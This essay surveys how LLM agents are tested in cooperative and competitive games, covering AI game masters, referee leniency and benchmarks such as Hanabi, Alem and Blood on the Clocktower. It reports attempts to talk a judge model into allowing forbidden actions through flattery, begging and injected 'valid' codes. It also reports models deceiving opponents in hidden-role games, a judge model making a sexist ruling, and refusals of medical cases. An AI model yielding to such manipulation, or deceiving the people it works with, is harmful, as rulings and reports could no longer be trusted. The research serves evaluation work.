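An AI group can also match human groups overall while its members behave differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, 625 players sat on a grid and chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or defect. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

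The researchers tried nine open models and continued with the one that came closest to the human results, a version of Llama 4 from 2025. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. The match is partly due to that selection, since some of the other models cooperated far more or far less than people do. It is also only approximate, since on the grid people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the agents 29%.

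Cooperation rates varied much more among individual people than among agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people cooperated between 20% and 54% of the time, and about two-thirds of agents between 22% and 36%.

The agents' small spread may be mostly due to chance rather than to differences in individual tendencies. If a game lasted 50 rounds and every agent cooperated at random 29% of the time, their cooperation rates would still have a standard deviation of about 6 points. On an uneven network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the agents' spread was close to the humans' (15 points against 16), so different surroundings can make similar agents act differently.

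The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This made some of the fluctuations more like those in human groups, but it didn't correct how the other agents made decisions. The three personas they tested made no real difference.

Averages can mislead in comparisons of role-playing parties as they can in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though players in a party usually want the same outcome. Suppose a human playing a cleric responds to nine out of ten calls for help and a human playing a thief responds to one, while the agents playing those characters each respond to five. Both pairs respond half the time on average, but the human pair is easier to plan around because the other players know to stay near the cleric.

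Averages can also hide leadership. In earlier studies of human conversation, leaders used "we" more and the others used "I" more. *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?* (2025) found that most models didn't reproduce this pattern in simulated groups. Researchers could check for it in the seven replayed games, but they would first have to exclude declarations of action, which nearly every player begins with "I".

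## Tests of the AI game master as referee

Players have a reason to stay near the cleric only if those who wander off get hurt, and the game master decides whether that happens. If the game master accepts impossible actions, steers the party back to the plot or rescues it from its mistakes, weak teamwork can look successful. In the Bristol experiments, Concordia's game master was a language model instructed to do some of that steering.

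### The same bad plan under two referees

Suppose a party has to cross a gap 15 feet wide. In Dungeons & Dragons, a character who takes a run-up can jump as many feet as its Strength score, which is 16 for the fighter, 12 for the cleric and 8 for the wizard. Without discussing it, each agent announces that its character runs and jumps. A rules engine would compare the scores with the width of the gap, and the cleric and the wizard would fall. A lenient game master would instead accept the cleric's claim that she jumped wider gaps in her youth, and let everyone across.

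| Plan | Under a rules engine | Under a lenient game master |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone jumps | Only the fighter crosses | All three cross |
| The fighter jumps with a rope and ties it for the others | All three cross | All three cross |

Using the rope takes cooperation, because someone has to notice that two of the characters can't make the jump. Under the lenient game master, the rope doesn't help the party and uses up a few turns, so a researcher who scored speed as well as success would rank the careless party higher.

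Most referees are lenient only some of the time. If a game master turns a share L of failures into successes, a party that should succeed with probability p will succeed with probability p + L(1 − p), and the gap between two parties' success rates shrinks to 1 − L times its true size. For example, if a good party should succeed 80% of the time and a poor one 30%, a game master that turns half of all failures into successes raises those rates to 90% and 65%. A researcher then needs more than three times as many games to detect the difference as with an accurate game master.

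A researcher who has measured L can correct for it if it is the same for both parties, but it probably differs because a referee's leniency depends on how players word their actions. In the Call of Cthulhu test by Chen and colleagues, the 22 models waived an average of 9.3% of the die rolls that the rules required. At that rate, if a session calls for ten such rolls and the errors are independent, the chance that the referee waives at least one is 62%. Three-quarters of the test cases used persuasive wording, so a party that describes its actions plainly would get fewer waived rolls, and a party of agents that often justify themselves could get more. Two models that plan equally well could therefore get different results because one argues better.

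Using a newer model as referee doesn't reliably reduce wrong rulings. GPT-5.4 made more of them than GPT-5 (18% against 14%), although GPT-5.5 made fewer (7%).

Players can also change the facts by insisting. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* gives the example of a player who claims to have taken a key yesterday, after the game has established that the only key is inside a locked room. Many models accept the claim and change the earlier facts to fit it. *STORY2GAME* (2025) describes players who suddenly fly or kill the villain at once. To address this, it builds a game engine for each story that ties new actions to the logic of that world.

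### A second model to check the players

Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, tried to make an AI game master stricter by adding another model. Their system, published in October 2026, runs whole adventures under simplified Dungeons & Dragons rules. One model writes the story, describes what happens and chooses the enemies' moves. Another, the judge, checks every action a player types before the game master sees it. (It rules on actions during play, unlike the model judges that score transcripts.)

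An adventure has three rooms and ends when the party beats the boss in the last one or dies. A turn of exploration works like this:

1. The player moves a character a fixed distance on the map and describes an action.
2. The judge receives the description, the character's condition, what the character can see and the state of the game. It answers a set of questions and accepts or rejects the action, giving a reason if it rejects it.
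3. The game master reads an accepted action along with a summary of the plot, a description of the room and the last three phases of play, then narrates the result.
4. It also writes a short summary for later prompts. If something has changed at a particular place, such as a broken object, the map square stores a note that returns to the prompt when a character comes near.

In combat, the judge checks the players' actions in the same way, and a twenty-sided die determines the outcome. Players can also heal a companion. Position on the map matters less than usual because the game groups together things within three squares of each other, along with anything connected to them through a series of such gaps, and treats the whole group as close enough to interact. Four characters in a line, each three squares from the next, therefore count as one group, even though the first and last are nine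 squares apart.

Nine experienced players tried the system. All of them had actions rejected, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. Berlaimont and colleagues take this as evidence that the system follows the rules. But six of the nine also found the checks easy to get around, and a referee can be right about most of the actions it rejects while letting many bad ones through. (With nine people, six out of nine is compatible with anything from about 35% to 88% of such players.)

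The system also restricted players when it shouldn't have. Six players felt that their choices had little effect, and five felt that the game master tended not to understand what they were trying to do. The judge blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical, but in the standard 2014 rules an ordinary arrow does half damage to a ghost.

In a worse case, a female character tried to leave the group to explore, and the judge refused because she was a girl, but it allowed a male character to do the same. Besides being sexist, such a ruling would corrupt a study of group behaviour. A researcher would see the party stay together and the women act less independently than the men, and might attribute the pattern to the players.

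Berlaimont and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini as the judge. All four are far behind the models of late 2026. The researchers tried 11 ways to make the judge allow a forbidden action, including begging, flattery, jokes, invented rules and typing the system's own code for "valid" into the request. Each method had ten prompts, and each model judged every prompt 20 times. The models usually refused. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, resisted best, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, allowed forbidden actions much more often.

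In several of the sample prompts, the player asks to open a chest two squares away, which is out of reach. Because the game's map is divided into squares, a line of code could measure the distance, and flattery would not affect the result.

Berlaimont and colleagues also had each model write 200 plots with the same theme and main characters. For every model, the average similarity between the plots' embeddings was above 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction. If an AI game master writes the adventures for an experiment, a hundred games will provide considerably fewer than a hundred independent tests.

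### Grading rulings in code

D20 Bench tests the game master without using a model to grade it. The developer of D20 Adventures, a free, open-source game with an AI game master, runs the benchmark on the game's rules engine. It has five scripted adventures and 48 single rulings, and each model attempts each one three times.

One of the rulings, D20 Bench's *Inspire and Thrust*, involves teamwork. During a fight in a warehouse, a bard called Ilya sings a verse to encourage Branka, then attacks a thug with a rapier. The model has to recognise both the attack and a use of Bardic Inspiration, which gives Branka an extra die to add to a later roll. If it missed the inspiration, Branka would lose that help. The model replies in a fixed format, and a program compares the reply with the right answer. The game rolls the dice and adds the character's bonus, so the model does no arithmetic.

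These scores are for December 2026. The column for all rulings combines the benchmark's four categories of ruling. One category covers invalid requests, such as using equipment the character doesn't own, haggling over a fixed price or attempting an impossible feat.

| Model | Overall score | Adventures finished cleanly | All rulings correct | Invalid requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
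| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 93 | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89 | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen4 Max | 86 | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84 | 73% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 78 | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 | 73% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69 | 53% | 85% | 92% |

The overall score matches the plain average of the adventure and ruling columns for all nine models. Grok 4.7 finished 14 of 15 adventure runs cleanly and got 138 of 144 rulings right, so its score is (93.3 + 95.8)/2, or about 95. Since the 15 runs count as much as the 144 rulings, one more clean adventure adds 3.3 points, while one more correct ruling adds only about a third of a point. The top three models are three points apart, so one adventure run could have changed their order.

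Most of the models are much better at single rulings than at whole adventures. Gemini 4 Hydrogen ruled correctly 95% of the time but finished only 60% of its adventures cleanly. Occasional errors add up over a whole game, as they did in the combat simulations. A researcher who chose a referee only for its accuracy on single rulings could still get many spoiled games.

The near-perfect results on invalid requests look better than those of Chen and colleagues or the CriticaLLM players. The models are newer than CriticaLLM's, but the test is also different. Each ruling is a single turn, and the prompt for Ilya's ruling contains about 29,000 characters of rules and notes on the scene. The developer wrote both the game and the tests, so the instructions probably suit the questions unusually well. But the developer publishes the prompts and the result of every run, so others can check the grading.

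The same prompt shows why finishing an adventure is weak evidence of how well the party played. According to its notes, a crash outside ends the warehouse fight after the third round at the latest. The thugs then run away and their leader surrenders. If nobody has opened the lockbox containing a map, one of the heroes grabs it on the way out. This keeps the story moving for people playing for fun, but a party that fought badly and never searched the warehouse leaves with the map anyway.

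A good referee can also be expensive. At the benchmark's prices, a study with 12,000 player actions would cost about $12 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $1,200 with Grok 4.7. At the benchmark's typical speeds, handling the actions one at a time would take DeepSeek roughly 14 hours and Grok roughly 87.

### Helping a human game master

Leaving the rulings to a person could avoid some of these problems. In *CALYPSO*, from 2023, Zhu and colleagues gave human game masters an assistant that used GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It summarised the monsters and setting for a scene and suggested ideas, but the game master decided what reached the players. The researchers invited 71 players and game masters to a shared online game and studied how they used the assistant over four months. Game masters found some of its text good enough to read out and used rougher ideas as starting points.

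The models in Zhu and colleagues' study made no rulings, so it didn't test refereeing. But human referees make mistakes too. Of the seven game masters interviewed before the study, one was overwhelmed by tracking the monsters while running the story, and another said that game masters often fail to use monsters' special abilities. When a game master forgets these abilities, the party has an easier fight than it should under the rules. Human referees also can't run hundreds of identical games, which experiments on AI parties usually need.

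### One prompt or two agents

*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of building an automated game master. The simpler version sent GPT-4 the whole conversation and one set of instructions. The other divided the work between a narrator, which used tools for fights, wounds and healing, and an archivist, which recorded characters and places in a database.

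Twelve people each played both versions alone. The version with two agents averaged higher on all 14 questions about the experience. Ratings for story coherence rose from 1.00 to 2.25, and for the player's sense of mastery from 0.68 to 2.33. Nine of the differences were significant by the usual standard, but with only 12 players, just the difference in mastery comes close to remaining significant after a strict correction for making 14 comparisons.

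The interviews give better evidence about leniency. Many players described the single-prompt version as too permissive, and one said it felt as if the player were guiding the game master. Another said that characters in the two-agent version wouldn't "just accept anything". The stricter game master didn't make players feel less free. Their average autonomy rating rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.67, though the increase could be due to chance.

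The second agent may not have caused the improvement. The new version also had tools, a database and worked examples in its prompts, and Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the examples account for most of the gain. A follow-up, *Narrative Adherence in LLM driven Games*, uses five agents and a graph of story milestones to keep the player on a written adventure. That should help with coherence, but steering the player also makes a party's success hard to interpret.

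### What to leave to code

Code can settle whatever the state of the game already determines, such as where everyone is, what they carry, how many spell slots they have left and what the dice show. DungeonBench's engine also lists every legal action, so players have nothing to argue about, but they can't try a plan that the programmer didn't think of.

A game master still needs judgement to work out what a player means, whether an unusual plan could work, how difficult it is and how a guard would react to a bribe. Chen and colleagues left social skills such as persuasion and intimidation out of their test because human game masters rule on them so differently. The 2014 rules also let a game master allow a roll for an unusually long jump, so even the 15-foot gap can't be settled by arithmetic alone.

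A model can also be lenient when code rolls the dice, by setting easier odds. In Jørgensen and colleagues' system, the narrator chooses whether each fighter's chance to hit is low, medium or high before the battle tool runs. In D20 Adventures, the model sets the difficulty of a check. If the character searching for the hidden compartment has a bonus of +5, lowering the difficulty from 15 to 10 raises the chance of success from 55% to 80%. A game master that did this for only one party would help that party about as much as an extra companion would.

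Researchers should therefore report the referee's model and full prompt, including any notes about how a scene must end, and state which rules the code enforced. They should also report the difficulty of each check, any rescues, and any actions that a content filter blocked. Filters interrupted fights for some players in Jørgensen and colleagues' study, and Claude models refused to rule on 43 of the cases in Chen and colleagues' study, most of them involving medicine.

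Researchers could measure the referee's errors by planting actions in ordinary games. Some would be impossible, like the cleric's jump, and others odd but legal, like the arrow fired at a ghost. Each action would be worded plainly in one version and persuasively in another. Researchers could also show the recorded actions to a second referee, preferably a person, and count how many of each party's successes depended on a ruling the second referee would not have made.

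## How these games compare with other multi-agent benchmarks

Most other multi-agent tests avoid arguments with a referee by using games whose rules cover every possible move. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* introduced Alem, the survival game with a warrior, a forager and a miner.

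Other multi-agent benchmarks include competition between players. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines four cooperative tasks with Werewolf and a bargaining game. (This is Kunlun Zhu, not the Andrew Zhu who led *CALYPSO* and *FIREBALL*.) SOTOPIA puts characters with private social goals into a conversation. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) and *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) each contain more than 20 games, most of which give players a reason to work against each other. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game of secret teams. CrucibleBench's *Old worlds for new agents* describes a text world in which one agent tries to win the trust of scripted characters.

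The table compares them with the San Diego simulator, D&D Agents, and with DungeonBench.

| Test | Goals | Control | Private information | Communication | Abilities | Length | Scoring | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D&D Agents | Shared by the party | One agent per hero | Little | Free messages | Differ by class | Ten turns | Engine log and model judges | None |
| DungeonBench | Shared by the party | One model for the party | None within the party | None | Differ by class | One to five fights | Wins and survival | None |
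| Hanabi | Shared | One agent per player | Each player's own cards | Hints only | Equal | Until the deck runs out or the team makes three mistakes | Points out of 25 | Experienced players |
| Alem | Shared | One agent per character | Each agent's surroundings | Free messages | Differ by role | Up to 10,000 steps | Share of maximum reward | One team of three |
| MultiAgentBench | Shared in four tasks, conflicting in two | One agent per role | Varies | Messages along set links | Differ by expertise | A few rounds to 20 | Rules and model judge | None |
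| SOTOPIA | Private, sometimes conflicting | One agent per character | Goals and secrets | Free conversation | Differ by character | One conversation | Model judge or people | Yes |
| SocialGym | Mostly conflicting | One agent per player | Varies | None to free | Differ in some games | Varies | Game rules | None |
| M3-Bench | Mixed | One agent per player | In the hardest games | With and without | Mostly equal | One choice to many rounds | Rules and model judge | 50 people |
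| Blood on the Clocktower | Shared within secret teams | One agent per player | Roles and teams | Public talk and private whispers | Differ by role | Until a team wins | Wins | None |
| CrucibleBench | One agent's own | One agent | Characters' trust levels | Remarks to scripted characters | Not applicable | 50 turns | State log and model judge | None |

### Working out what a partner means

In Hanabi, players work together to build five coloured stacks of cards, each running from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a shared token on a hint, such as pointing out which of another player's cards are red. Players can't say anything else about the cards.

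The card game Hanabi tests whether players can infer why a teammate gave a hint, and it leaves out nearly everything else that a team does. Suppose the red stack has reached 2, and a player learns from a teammate's hint that one of their cards is red, but not its number. Hints are scarce, so the teammate probably wants them to play the card, which would mean it is a 3.

Ramesh and colleagues gave each player its own copy of a model and ran 40 games per model, ten for each team size from two to five. The best models, most of them from 2025, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and specialised search programs score more than 23. Models without extended reasoning generally scored below 10.

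The prompt affected scores a good deal. On one five-player deal, Grok 3 mini averaged 12.2 points with a minimal prompt, though one early defeat lowered that average. It averaged 16.1 with a prompt that listed what each card could be, explained strategy and had the model calculate probabilities. DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games, but it had scored 6 on SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark. The difference between those two scores is much larger than the differences among the leading models.

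A low Hanabi score is also weak evidence that agents would cooperate poorly in a role-playing game, where a player who doesn't understand a remark can ask what it meant.

### Separating teamwork from ability

Alem's agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some targets need two or three agents to act in the same step. Others need a handover, where one agent starts the job and another finishes it within a short time. Any agent can attempt any job, but only the specialist always succeeds. A forager who tries the miner's work, for example, succeeds 70%, 40% or 10% of the time, depending on the difficulty.

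Raising α also shortens the time for handovers and means that more targets need the whole team. The map stays the same, so researchers can make cooperation harder without changing the rest of the world. They also score ordinary progress and coordination separately. These results are for the hardest setting and are percentages of the maximum reward.

| Team | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
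| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

The models date from 2024 to early 2026 and averaged about 6% on both kinds of reward together. Each model played 10 or 20 games per setting. The human team played this setting only once and stopped after 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, but still earned more than any model.

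GPT-5.4 made twice as much ordinary progress as the small Gemma model but earned less than half as much for coordination. Its agents made more trades than Gemini's (49 against 29 per evaluation) but revived fallen teammates half as often. Counting only trades would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.4's team above Gemini's.

In Alem, removing messages cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5 to 5.3, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. In *CooperBench*, by contrast, messages between programming agents didn't raise the success rate. The difference may be because Alem's agents often need to agree on when to act, which a short message can settle. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with timing.

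Agents found handovers easier than simultaneous actions. Since Dungeons & Dragons characters take turns in combat, a party mostly needs the easier kind.

Mixing models caused more trouble in Alem than in Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues found that mixed Hanabi teams scored higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one. In Alem, a team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 for coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6 after the three models swapped roles. Each model scored higher when teamed with copies of itself (17.5, 9.5 and 8.8). Hanabi's rules limit what a hint can mean, whereas agents that write freely may differ in what they report and when. This is an early result, based on only ten games per mixed team, but it matters for anyone who wants models from several companies to play together.

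### Asking a judge about teamwork

In MultiAgentBench, agents write research proposals, build structures in Minecraft, find database faults, write software and play two competitive games. A language model rates the agents' communication and planning, and the average of the two ratings is their coordination score. The five models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B got a coordination score of 75 and a task score of 0.21. Zhu and colleagues conclude that coordination doesn't make up for weak execution. But the judge may also have been rewarding talk that sounded organised. In all four cooperative tasks, whichever of the three Llama models had the lowest task score also had the highest coordination score among them, or tied for it.

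Another of the benchmark's measures penalises a sensible division of labour. The judge records which agents contributed to each milestone, and the measure is

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where N is the number of agents, M the number of milestones and nⱼ the number to which agent j contributed. If four agents divide eight milestones equally and each works alone, the result is 8/(4 × 8), or 25%. If all four take part in every milestone, it is 100%. A party that sends the rogue to scout while the cleric tends the wounded would do badly on this measure.

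*TeamBench* (2026) recommends anchoring such scores to fixed graders or human-checked outcomes, and reporting how often the judge disagrees with them. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reused MultiAgentBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for every model. Using a single judge removes differences between judges, but not that judge's consistent errors.

SOTOPIA also relies on judges, because a conversation between a buyer and a seller has no official winner. When He and colleagues applied its scoring guide to games that do have winners, the judge's scores agreed with the outcome in 92.5% of comparisons between two players, counting a tie as half an agreement. This result is encouraging, but a judge who reads a whole game can often see who won, a clue that ordinary conversations don't provide.

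### Games with rivals

SocialGym (He et al.) has 22 games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, and the rules of each game determine its result. In 4,588 games with ten models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o had the highest overall ratings. The overall rating covers only the 18 competitive games, not the four games of cooperation and coordination, so a high rating is mainly evidence of skill against opponents.

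Some of those games still involve teams. In Chameleon, the citizens know a secret word and have to find the one player who doesn't. GPT-5 mini never gave the word away as a clue, but in 70% of its games it named the word while explaining its suspicions. A caught Chameleon guessed the word 63% of the time when a citizen had named it, compared with 15% when nobody had. Sharing reasoning with allies is normally good teamwork, but in this game the opponent could hear it too.

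M3-Bench has 24 games, ranging from single choices to hidden-role games. Xie and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from late 2025, and 50 people who each completed every game with and without messages. They scored behaviour, written reasoning and communication separately. In the hardest group of games, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale, a version that reasons at length, scored 94 for reasoning and 58 for communication, while the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76 and 75. In a tabletop game, an agent like Speciale might work out how a trap operates without telling the other players.

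Model judges produced the reasoning and communication scores, so these scores have the same weakness as MultiAgentBench's coordination score. The best models outperformed humans on task outcomes, but humans were more consistent across the three scores.

### Secret teams

In Blood on the Clocktower, only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the evil team's leader, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

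Patel ran 386 ranked games in which each team consisted of copies of one model. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the Demon and posed as an Investigator, a good role that detects evil players. An evil teammate whose power would keep working after death whispered "I'm expendable" to the Demon and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power to confirm that the teammate had been evil. The good players trusted the Demon for the rest of the game and lost.

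This is much closer to a Dungeons & Dragons party than most of the other tests. The evil players share a goal, have different powers, and can make plans in private. The scheme also depended on what the good players would discover the next day. But the teammates were copies of the same model, which probably made it easier for them to agree on a plan. In *Time to Talk*, by contrast, the agent played Mafia with people.

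GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, came first. Its rating was about 430 Elo points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them. But the rating combines results from the good and evil teams. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic came from playing on the good team, and that the two companies' models were almost equal on the evil team. The overall ranking is therefore poor evidence about which models conspire best.

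Clocktower Radio, a separate benchmark based on the same game, publishes each model's win rates as good and as evil. On its spring 2026 leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had almost identical ratings (1747 and 1743). Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and 58% as evil. They had played only 34 and 26 matches, respectively, so the margins of error are wide.

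### Earning a character's trust

CrucibleBench has 12 rooms, 14 items and four scripted characters whose trust and suspicion run from 0 to 100. In one run, GPT-5.4 found a signet ring, asked the captain of the watch whether it was his, and gave it to him. The captain's trust rose to 75, and he agreed to recommend the agent to the watch. This completed the objective in 14 of the 50 turns.

Each of the 13 models, mostly from 2025 and early 2026, made 50 runs. A common failure was to keep talking to a character after the approach had stopped working. The leading models made at least eight remarks to one character in 14% to 66% of their runs.

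CrucibleBench's ranking depended heavily on a model that classified the dialogue. Without the two parts of the score that relied on the classifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third to ninth and DeepSeek R1 rose from seventh to second. The classifier agreed with an independent judge on 85% of the dialogue for one tested model and 22% for another, so a single average would have hidden the problem.

Trusting a companion in the party is different from trusting the captain, who needs nothing from the agent and can't let it down. A companion can promise to guard the door and then leave.

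### Which tests would catch a missing warning

Suppose a rogue notices a tripwire and says nothing. The fighter walks into it and loses 10 hit points, but the party still wins the fight. Here is how similar failures would appear in other multi-agent benchmarks.

| Test | Similar failure | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| D&D Agents | The rogue's agent sends no warning | Probably none, since no score covers messages |
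| DungeonBench | Impossible, because one model controls both characters | None |
| Hanabi | A player lets a companion discard a card the team needs | Usually lost points |
| Alem | An agent doesn't tell the others about a joint task | Lower coordination reward |
| MultiAgentBench | An agent keeps a finding to itself | Depends on whether the judge notices |
| SOTOPIA | A character leaves out something useful | Depends on the character's private goal |
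| SocialGym and Clocktower | A player keeps evidence from allies | Perhaps a defeat, with no cause given |
| M3-Bench | An agent's reasoning includes a danger that its messages omit | Possibly a gap between the two scores |
| CrucibleBench | Impossible, because there are no teammates | None |

Hanabi and Alem would expose a failure like the rogue's silence because their scores depend on shared information. M3-Bench comes closest to revealing the cause, since a researcher can compare what the agent wrote privately with what it told the others. A count of victories would miss the failure. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues that success on a task is necessary but not sufficient evidence of coordination, because more computing power can also produce success.

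A role-playing simulator could detect the failure without a judge. *QUACK* (2026) reconstructs where each agent went in a social deduction game and checks its statements against that record. Even for the best of three models, 15.1% of the checkable claims about places and movements were false. This method would catch a rogue who falsely said the corridor was clear. To catch a rogue who said nothing, the software would also need to list what each character had seen and check whether that character then warned the others.

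### What role-playing games add and what they cost

Tabletop role-playing games combine unequal roles, open conversation and binding rules. Hanabi's players have equal abilities and can barely communicate. In SOTOPIA, characters can talk freely, but no game engine checks whether the actions they describe are possible. Alem and Blood on the Clocktower also combine all three features.

The bigger difference is that tabletop players aren't limited to a fixed list of actions. An Alem agent chooses from 60 actions, while a party facing a guarded door can bribe the guard, start a fire as a distraction or dress the wizard as an officer. The players have to agree on a plan that the rules don't specify, and their characters' personalities may give them reasons to disagree.

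The existing experiments mostly lack this advantage. DungeonBench offers a list of legal moves, and D&D Agents accepts only the tool calls that its programmers defined. The Bristol games allowed almost any action, but a language model decided what worked, so the rules weren't reliably binding.

Long games are also expensive. CrucibleBench's 650 runs cost $99.59, or about 15 cents each. By Ismayilov and colleagues' figures, one DungeonBench day takes at least 23 million tokens (328 decisions at 70,000 tokens each), which would cost $23 at an assumed price of $1 per million. For Blood on the Clocktower, Patel spent about $20,000 on building the system and running the games, or roughly $50 per ranked game.

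Changing one thing at a time is harder in a role-playing game. Giving the goblins more hit points makes a fight harder for a lone hero as well as for a team. To imitate Alem, a researcher would have to keep the fight the same and change only how much the heroes depend on each other, for instance by letting one, two or all four of them open a magical lock.

Role-playing sessions are also harder to score. A Hanabi game ends with a score out of 25, while a role-playing session may have several different outcomes, such as a rescued prisoner, a burnt village and the players' enjoyment. Even when the rules define a clear winner, code can get the result wrong. According to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026), its software sometimes ended games incorrectly until April 28, 2026, because it removed a poison before checking whether a team had won.

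### Do the rankings agree?

The benchmarks share few models, but three pairs allow a rough check against CrucibleBench. The Clocktower difference comes from Blanco's figures.

| Models compared | Another benchmark | CrucibleBench objectives completed | CrucibleBench score with little use of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Alem, coordination: 17.5% and 4.2% | 48% and 68% | 3.71 and 3.88 |
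| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Clocktower: Opus about 150 Elo points ahead | 30% and 68% | 3.93 and 3.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 | M3-Bench, behaviour in the hardest games: 76 and 71 | 24% and 40% | 3.60 and 3.44 |

CrucibleBench reverses the order in all three pairs when models are scored by how often they completed their objective. Only the first pair is reversed on the score that makes little use of the classifier. Some disagreement is unsurprising because CrucibleBench has no teammates, and several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, these results give no reason to expect the best model in one benchmark to be the best in another.

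Model rankings vary from game to game even when the same researchers run every game. In SocialGym, Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. Gemma 3 4B ranked third in the bluffing games, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B ranked last. The rankings for hidden-role games and alliance games agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88, although there were only two alliance games.

The rules for talking can change a result as well. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Huang and Xiao with Mafia groups of 8 to 46 agents. In all nine group compositions, agents were better at identifying hidden enemies when everyone could post at once than when no one could talk. Making them take turns removed most of that benefit. If models are tested on different versions of Mafia, a difference in their scores could therefore come from the speaking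 order.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) combines results from ten games whose scores are on different scales. It converts the outcomes into comparisons between two models and fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), where s is a model's strength. It weights the games so that the ones with the most matches don't dominate. Playing more where the models' order was still uncertain reduced the number of episodes by about 62%. Ranking models on role-playing games alongside others would therefore take fewer episodes, but the separate results for each game would be more useful than the combined strength for choosing a party member.

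### Do scores predict teamwork in real work?

No study appears to have tested whether a model's score in any of these games predicts how well it works in a team on a real task. CrucibleBench states that its results don't yet predict how agents perform in actual use, and He and colleagues caution that their correlations don't establish that their findings carry over to interactions with people.

The most relevant positive result comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters) on Hanabi games in which a model judge had rated every possible move. The trained model's score on a separate cooperative guessing game rose by 11 percentage points, so practice at one cooperative game can help with another. But the model also improved by 6.4 points on questions about the order of events, which suggests that some of the gain came from better general reasoning.

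SocialGym provides less encouraging evidence. After playing Werewolf, GPT-5 mini wrote itself a strategy guide, and its win rate when playing the werewolves rose from 37% to 67%. When He and colleagues had models write guides based on other games, the average results didn't improve. This doesn't contradict the Hanabi result, because prompted advice is a weaker intervention than training.

*CooperBench* is the closest of these benchmarks to real work. It has 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, and human-written tests check the combined code. But none of its five models appears in D&D Agents, DungeonBench, Alem, SocialGym, M3-Bench or CrucibleBench, so readers can't directly compare the published scores.

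General ability would complicate such a comparison anyway. Across SocialGym's ten models, ratings in hidden-role games had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A strong model will probably do well at both Dungeons & Dragons and programming, even if its teamwork is poor.

Researchers could allow for this by testing each model alone and in a team, on both the dungeon and the programming tasks, and comparing how much performance drops with teamwork in each. Khatua and colleagues found that this drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, so those would be the best to use. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the two drops would take about 29 models (at 5% significance and 80% power), and more if the measurements were noisy.
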